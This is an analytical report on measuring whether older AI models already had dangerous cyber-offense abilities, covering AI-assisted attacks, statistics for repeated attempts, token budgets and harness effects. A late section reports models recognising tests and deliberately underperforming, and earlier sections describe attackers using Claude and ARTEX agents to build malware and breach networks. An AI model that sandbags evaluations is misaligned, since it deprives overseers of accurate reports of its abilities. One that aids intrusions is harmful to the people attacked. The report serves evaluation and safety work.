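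Most of the 832 banned accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69 percent used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network, but their risk scores averaged 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. AISI's ranges test this later stage of an attack most heavily, so they measure something few of the banned users were doing.

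Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and didn't separate the results by model. Several Claude models came out during the year, so the data can't show whether the riskier behaviour came from better models, better software around them or more practice.

### The attacks on governments in late 2026

In late 2026, press reports described attacks on the European Commission, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Canadian government as AI-assisted. Officials have confirmed far more about the Commission attack than about the other two.

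The European Commission detected the attack on its systems on 22 October. On 19 November its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that had misused a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He didn't name the tool or the attackers. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller breach.

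Politico reported that the attack had disrupted payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Politico also reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, a program that coordinates AI agents to look for security weaknesses.

Even if Politico is right, the tool's name doesn't show which model the attackers used, because ARTEX can work with different language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that ARTEX first appeared in July 2026. The attackers could therefore have run new software with an old model.

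The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an attack on 26 November and took a range of services offline. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) quotes the department's statement, which describes "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" and doesn't mention AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the government hadn't identified any tool and that its assessment was not a completed forensic finding.

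There is even less evidence about Canada. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, but cites no official and gives no details. In all three cases, naming the model would be a guess, and too little is public to say whether the attackers needed a recent one.

### A rise in attacks on ordinary weaknesses

The NCSC provides better evidence about attacks in general. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were using programs like ARTEX, usually with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers. The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave them "no new capability".

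The NCSC's explanation suggests that the attacks didn't depend on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, because attackers looking for default passwords and badly configured systems don't need a model that can find zero-days. Open-weight models had become fairly capable by then. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, released in July, completed AISI's weakly defended network in one of ten attempts. Still, resellers can supply closed models too, so some of these attacks may have involved quite recent ones.

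Nobody has published a good count of the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security company, found such programs on 8,105 internet-connected machines. Another company, Censys, found about 1,500 copies of ARTEX, roughly 10 percent of them on machines that also ran a tool commonly used in attacks. Legitimate security testers also use these programs, so the figures measure how widely the software has spread, not how many organisations it has harmed.

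The NCSC's annual figures don't help either, because they cover attacks of every kind and stop on 31 August, just before the rise began. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the total as 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant.

### What nobody gets to see

Investigators know only about the attacks that someone detected, and they often can't tell whether AI was involved. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one case as unusual because the attackers had left their development software on a device that the company could examine. In many other cases, AI leaves no visible trace in the victim's records. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

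Anthropic can see what people ask its own models to do, but not what they do with open-weight models on their own machines, so its cases can't show how much attackers rely on open-weight models. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable, so their success rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary misuse. There may be a bias in the other direction too. The NCSC observed in March 2026 that models tended to make a lot of noise when they attacked, so quieter and more skilful operations could be missing from the record.

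The people who report attacks also have reasons to emphasise AI. For a victim, an attack by advanced AI is less embarrassing than one that succeeded because of an old password. Security companies sell protection against such attacks, and a developer can use a dramatic case to show how powerful its model is. Anthropic used its account of GTG-1002 to argue that defenders need Claude as well. Woodward and Rogoyski say that some developers' warnings about cyber risks spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt".

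This is a reason to give more trust to the parts of Anthropic's reports that outsiders can check than to an estimate such as 80 to 90 percent. I don't think it is a good reason to dismiss the reports, because a company also takes a risk when it admits that spies and criminals used its product, and Anthropic described Claude's mistakes in some detail.

Even a complete and honest record would not show uplift, because nobody can observe the same attack without the model. The hacktivist got into at least 14 organisations with Claude's help, but Claude may have added two or 12 of those, depending on how many the same person could have entered without it. Anthropic tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This method is reasonable when one person appears to be doing the work of a team, but it depends on the investigators' estimate of what that person could have done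 alone.

Comparing attackers who used different models doesn't solve this. The hacktivist may have used a newer version of Claude than GTG-1002 did. If GTG-1002's "handful" was five, the hacktivist also had twice its success rate, 33 percent against 17 percent. But with numbers this small, the gap could be due to chance, and a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a bank.

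## How to test whether an older model has reached its limit

When a new model succeeds at a test task, evaluators can give the same task to its predecessor, which they can't do with a real attack. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same tools and budget and enough attempts, neither has seen the answers, and the evaluators make a serious effort to get the older model's best performance. Hardly any of the comparisons made in 2025 and 2026 met all of these conditions.

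### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

A weaker model may seem to match a stronger one because it was given an easier task. The small models Fort tested seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview at recognising software flaws, but he had shown them the function to examine, while Mythos Preview had to search for it.

Differences in tools can even reverse which of two models scores higher. A model that carries out long tasks runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a memory of its work. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages, tested two successive Claude models in the same harnesses. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed on one attempt in two of those harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

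| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (older) | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (newer) | 92.3% | 69.8% |

The newer Claude model is better in either harness, but someone who ran the older one in Claude Code and the newer one in Codex would conclude that Claude had become about 10 points worse. OpenAI's expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra left a similar doubt, because OpenAI reported no such tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools.

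A model with a larger budget has an advantage, as when a pricing error let Astra spend nearly twice its allowance on some of the Erdős problems. Because Astra's tokens cost more than Sol's, evaluators also have to choose between giving the models equal money and equal tokens. Equal money is better for predicting what a user on a fixed budget will get, and equal tokens are better for comparing the models themselves.

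The test material has to be newer than the training data of both the older and the newer model. The newer model's data usually end later, so published solutions tend to inflate its score more. OpenAI replaced the original ExploitBench flaws for this reason.

If a model gets too few attempts, it can seem unable to solve a problem it can sometimes solve. Sol got only one try at each Erdős problem, so its failures show little about what it could do in ten tries.

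Testers also need to work on the older model's prompts and tools. Developers have little commercial reason to spend weeks doing this for a model they are about to replace. Testers also need a version that doesn't refuse the task, because refusals, such as those of o3 and Claude Opus 4 in RAND's DNA-design study, are not evidence that a model can't do it.

An older and a newer model may work best in different harnesses, so testing both with the same tools can fail to show the older model's best performance. Evaluators can run both models in both harnesses, as *PolyWorkBench* did. Comparing the models within one harness shows what changed between them, but the older model's best result in any harness is the better estimate of its limit.

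### How many attempts are enough

If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An older model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In 50 attempts, it has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

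If a model fails all *n* attempts, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the one-sided 95 percent upper limit. The table gives this limit for different values of *n* and shows what it would mean for an attacker who can make 50 attempts.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
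| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 26% |

Evaluators would need about 216 failures in a row to show with this confidence that the attacker has less than an even chance of succeeding. That is more than four times as many attempts as the attacker makes, and the ratio stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a private copy of a program, from targets that change after each attempt, such as a login page that locks an account. When a target allows only one chance, the relevant measure is the success rate on a single attempt, which 20 or 30 attempts may be enough to estimate.

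Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Suppose each gets ten attempts, and the newer one succeeds three times and the older one never. If the models were equally good, the three successes would be scattered at random among the 20 attempts. There are 1,140 ways to place them, and in 120 of those all three belong to the newer model. The one-sided probability is therefore 120/1,140, or about 0.11, which is weak evidence of a difference. Four successes against none would give a probability of about 0.04, and ten against none would give about 1 in 185,000.

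In AISI's tests, the later version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Smaller gaps are almost no evidence that one model is better. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 at first completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and had five successes between them, Mythos Preview would lead by at least that much half the time.

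Even ten successes against none shows only that the newer model is better. The same 20 attempts leave the older model's limit almost unknown.

If the older model sometimes succeeds, evaluators can estimate its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*. With *c* successes in *N* attempts, the standard estimate is

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and a user will make five. There are 15,504 possible groups of five attempts, and 8,568 of them contain no success, so the estimate is about 45 percent. The obvious shortcut, 1 − 0.9⁵, gives 41 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. Neither method can predict what the model could do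 after further training, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

These calculations assume that every attempt uses the same setup and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. They also apply to only one task at a time. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks are not the same as one attempt at each of 100 tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, therefore calculates its uncertainty from the number of tasks instead of the number of attempts.

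Random variation is also large enough to matter on ordinary benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs on a set of programming problems and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. A new model that scores 3 points higher than its predecessor in a single run may be no better.

A newer model may also be better in one respect and worse in another. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Sol and GPT-6 Astra both passed 44 percent of the time on a single attempt, but Sol had an 18 percent chance of passing all eight of eight attempts, compared with 13 percent for Astra. The gap is small, but this auditing test did not show the large improvement seen on cyber tests.

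Evaluators should also fix the number of attempts beforehand. If they stop as soon as the newer model succeeds, or add attempts only for the model they expect to do better, the probabilities above no longer hold. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering such choices before an evaluation starts.

### From success rate to cost per success

A model that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average. If each attempt costs *c*, the average cost per success is

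*c* / *p*

Suppose an older model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 5 percent of the time, while a newer one costs $30 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. A success costs $40 on average with the older model and $50 with the newer one. The newer model succeeds 12 times as often, but an attacker who can retry freely would save money with the older one.

Failures can also have costs beyond the tokens, such as lost materials. If each failure costs an extra *f*, the average cost per success becomes

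*c* / *p* + *f*(1 − *p*) / *p*

If each failure costs an extra $100, a success costs about $1,940 with the older model, which fails 19 times for each success, and about $117 with the newer one. So the same improvement in reliability can be worth a great deal to someone inside a monitored network but nothing to someone testing a private copy of a program.

Cost per success also shows how little a few failures can rule out. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, and a full run cost about $85. Its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 percent, which would put the average cost of a complete attack at about $330. A criminal group could easily afford that, so the ten failures are weak evidence that the older model was useless to one.

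Prices per attempt can differ far more than performance. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, describes tests that the evaluation company Vals ran on simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81 percent of the objectives at $17 to $46 per attempt, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent at $2 to $3. These percentages count objectives, not completed attacks, so we can't use them to calculate the cost of a completed attack. The OpenAI model's lead was wider on the harder network, where it met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

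The token limit also affects the cost per success, which AISI and Irregular calculated at different limits in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. With a very low limit, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the limit rises, then increases again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants successes cheaply. An evaluator trying to find the most the model can do needs a higher token limit, because the model may first solve the hardest tasks only after the average cost has started to rise.

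### Reading a curve of performance against budget

Evaluators can also plot a model's score against the number of tokens it has used. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound, and the older model would probably have done better with more tokens. If the score has levelled off, extra tokens are no longer helping, which suggests that the model has reached its limit under those conditions.

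In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The team, mostly from AISI, ran each model five times on each task, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. To decide whether a curve had levelled off, they divided the gain over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to get the gain per tenfold increase. They counted a result below 1 percentage point as weak growth.

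By this standard, a score that rises from 40 to 41 percent as the budget doubles from 5 to 10 million tokens is still growing at 3.3 points per tenfold increase in budget, although the line would look almost flat. The standard is too fine for a small benchmark. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, with 60 runs in each condition, so one late success could turn a "flat" curve into a rising one.

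On AISI's hacking exercises, the curves of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 did so because it had run out of ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. Interpreting a plateau therefore requires knowing how much of the task the model had completed.

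The test itself can also cause a plateau, through a time limit, a cap on the number of actions or poor handling of long histories. McFadyen and colleagues stopped runs in which a model kept submitting nearly the same answer. On three of the benchmarks, that rule ended at least 92 percent of the runs in which models got no feedback. As a result, few of those runs used their whole budget. The models had apparently stopped producing new approaches, but a fresh start or a different tool might have led to some.

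Evaluators looking for an older model's best performance should try both one long run and several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten short runs, the average chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 42 to 61 percent. The benefit tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks where they tested this, so a comparison based on one long run favours the newer model. The gain is useful only if the user can recognise the right answer among the ten.

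A small token budget can also hide progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the cyber tasks it could handle from those that take a human about 40 minutes to those that take about 4 hours. Newer models generally gained more from the larger budget, so if an older and a newer model both get too few tokens, evaluators may underestimate the newer one more and conclude that little has changed.

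The only way to tell whether a model needed more tokens is to extend its budget and measure how its success rate changes. Hitting the token limit doesn't prove that it needed more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached its limit in about 81 percent of its failures on a set of hacking tasks, yet a substantially larger budget hardly improved its success rate.

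### How far a fixed model can improve

Developers can make an existing model much more useful with better prompts, tools and similar methods. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that estimates the gains are comparable to using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that tools and step-by-step reasoning raised performance on an older cyber benchmark up to 20-fold, which is possible only when the original score is very low.

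These gains can take little computing. Wei and colleagues let an open-weight model from 2024 improve its own prompts, workflow and training, using only eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. Its performance on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40 percent relative to its starting point. Since their methods included further training, the result is evidence of what someone with a model's parameters could do, but it overstates what a customer who can only send the model requests could achieve.

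The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on a test of general research tasks. The choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by up to 28 points, excluding runs affected by a software fault. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. One harness also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

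*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code also barely changed the result. METR's harnesses were already good, which may be why switching gained so little, as the largest improvements tend to come from fixing a poor setup.

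Researchers also disagree about whether better models depend less on their harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a study in which weaker models were more sensitive to it. Starace had predicted the same, but among the Claude models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a harness good enough for either the newer or the older model is good enough for the other.

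A better harness may raise a model's score by letting it do new tasks, or by helping it succeed more often on tasks it could already do. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) separated these effects by giving models many attempts. With an improved harness, a small open-weight model beat one about six times its size by 16 points on a legal test with one attempt each per question. With 64 attempts, the larger model led by 4 points. Most of the small model's gain had come from questions it could already answer occasionally.

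But one of their examples shows that even a very long series of failures can mislead. A small model had to name a film's producer, but its harness kept repeating the same search, so the model never found the necessary page in 128 runs. With an improved harness, the same model answered correctly in 122 of 128 runs. Statistically, 128 failures rule out a success rate above about 2.3 percent, but only with that harness. Evaluators therefore also have to read the records of failed runs to see what stopped the model.

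Evaluators can always try another prompt or tool, and Google DeepMind's researchers see no clear point at which they have done enough testing. The researchers suggest aiming for the effort a motivated attacker would make. This is a reasonable standard, but a state agency and a lone criminal would make very different efforts. A claim about an older model's limit should therefore specify the attacker, tools, budget and number of attempts.

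### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes the model tries equally hard in a test and in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. It also cites experiments in which making a model more or less aware of being tested changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied.

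A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously or perform below its ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes growing evidence of such underperformance. More attempts don't solve this, because a model that holds back every time can fail a hundred times at a task it is able to do. Underperformance can also bias a comparison between two models in either direction, depending on which is affected more.

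Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work and check failed runs for signs that the model gave up unusually early. They can also train the model further on similar tasks. If a small amount of training produces a sudden, large improvement, the model may already have had the ability. Google DeepMind's researchers recommend this kind of effort partly as a check against hidden abilities.

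### What each kind of test can show

Several other test designs can include repeating the work with an older model. The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Without Opus 4.6, the experts could have reported only that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own systems, every model found some worth fixing, so that kind of help did not require the best model.

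| Design | About the new model | About the older model | About the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well it does on fixed tasks, until the scores reach the maximum | The same, if it gets equal conditions; a low score may reflect refusals or a small budget | Little directly, because the tasks may not be the ones that hold people up |
| Human trial | How much it helps the people in the trial | Nothing, unless a separate group uses it | The best evidence of uplift, but only for similar people and tasks |
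| Cyber range | Whether it can complete a long attack alone, and how reliably | Success settles that it can; failures only limit its plausible success rate | That similar networks may be at risk, but not how it would fare against an alert security team |
| Expert-led test | What it can do with skilled help; one verified success is enough | Usually nothing, unless the experts repeat the work with it | What a skilled, well-funded attacker might achieve, with little evidence about novices |
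| Replication with an older model | Whether its success is really new | The best evidence of its limit, especially with varied tools and many attempts | Whether a danger existed before the new release |
| Incident record | Often little, because investigators rarely know which version attackers used | That it was good enough for some real attacks, if the version is known | That harm occurred, but not how much the model added |

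Repeating an existing test can also be cheap. AISI would need 59 failures in a row to exclude, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above 5 percent for Sol on Zero Energy. If each run cost $429, the median for a success with GPT-6 Astra, the tokens would cost about $25,000. By contrast, repeating the $1.9 million Active Site laboratory trial with an older model would require new participants and another eight weeks of work.
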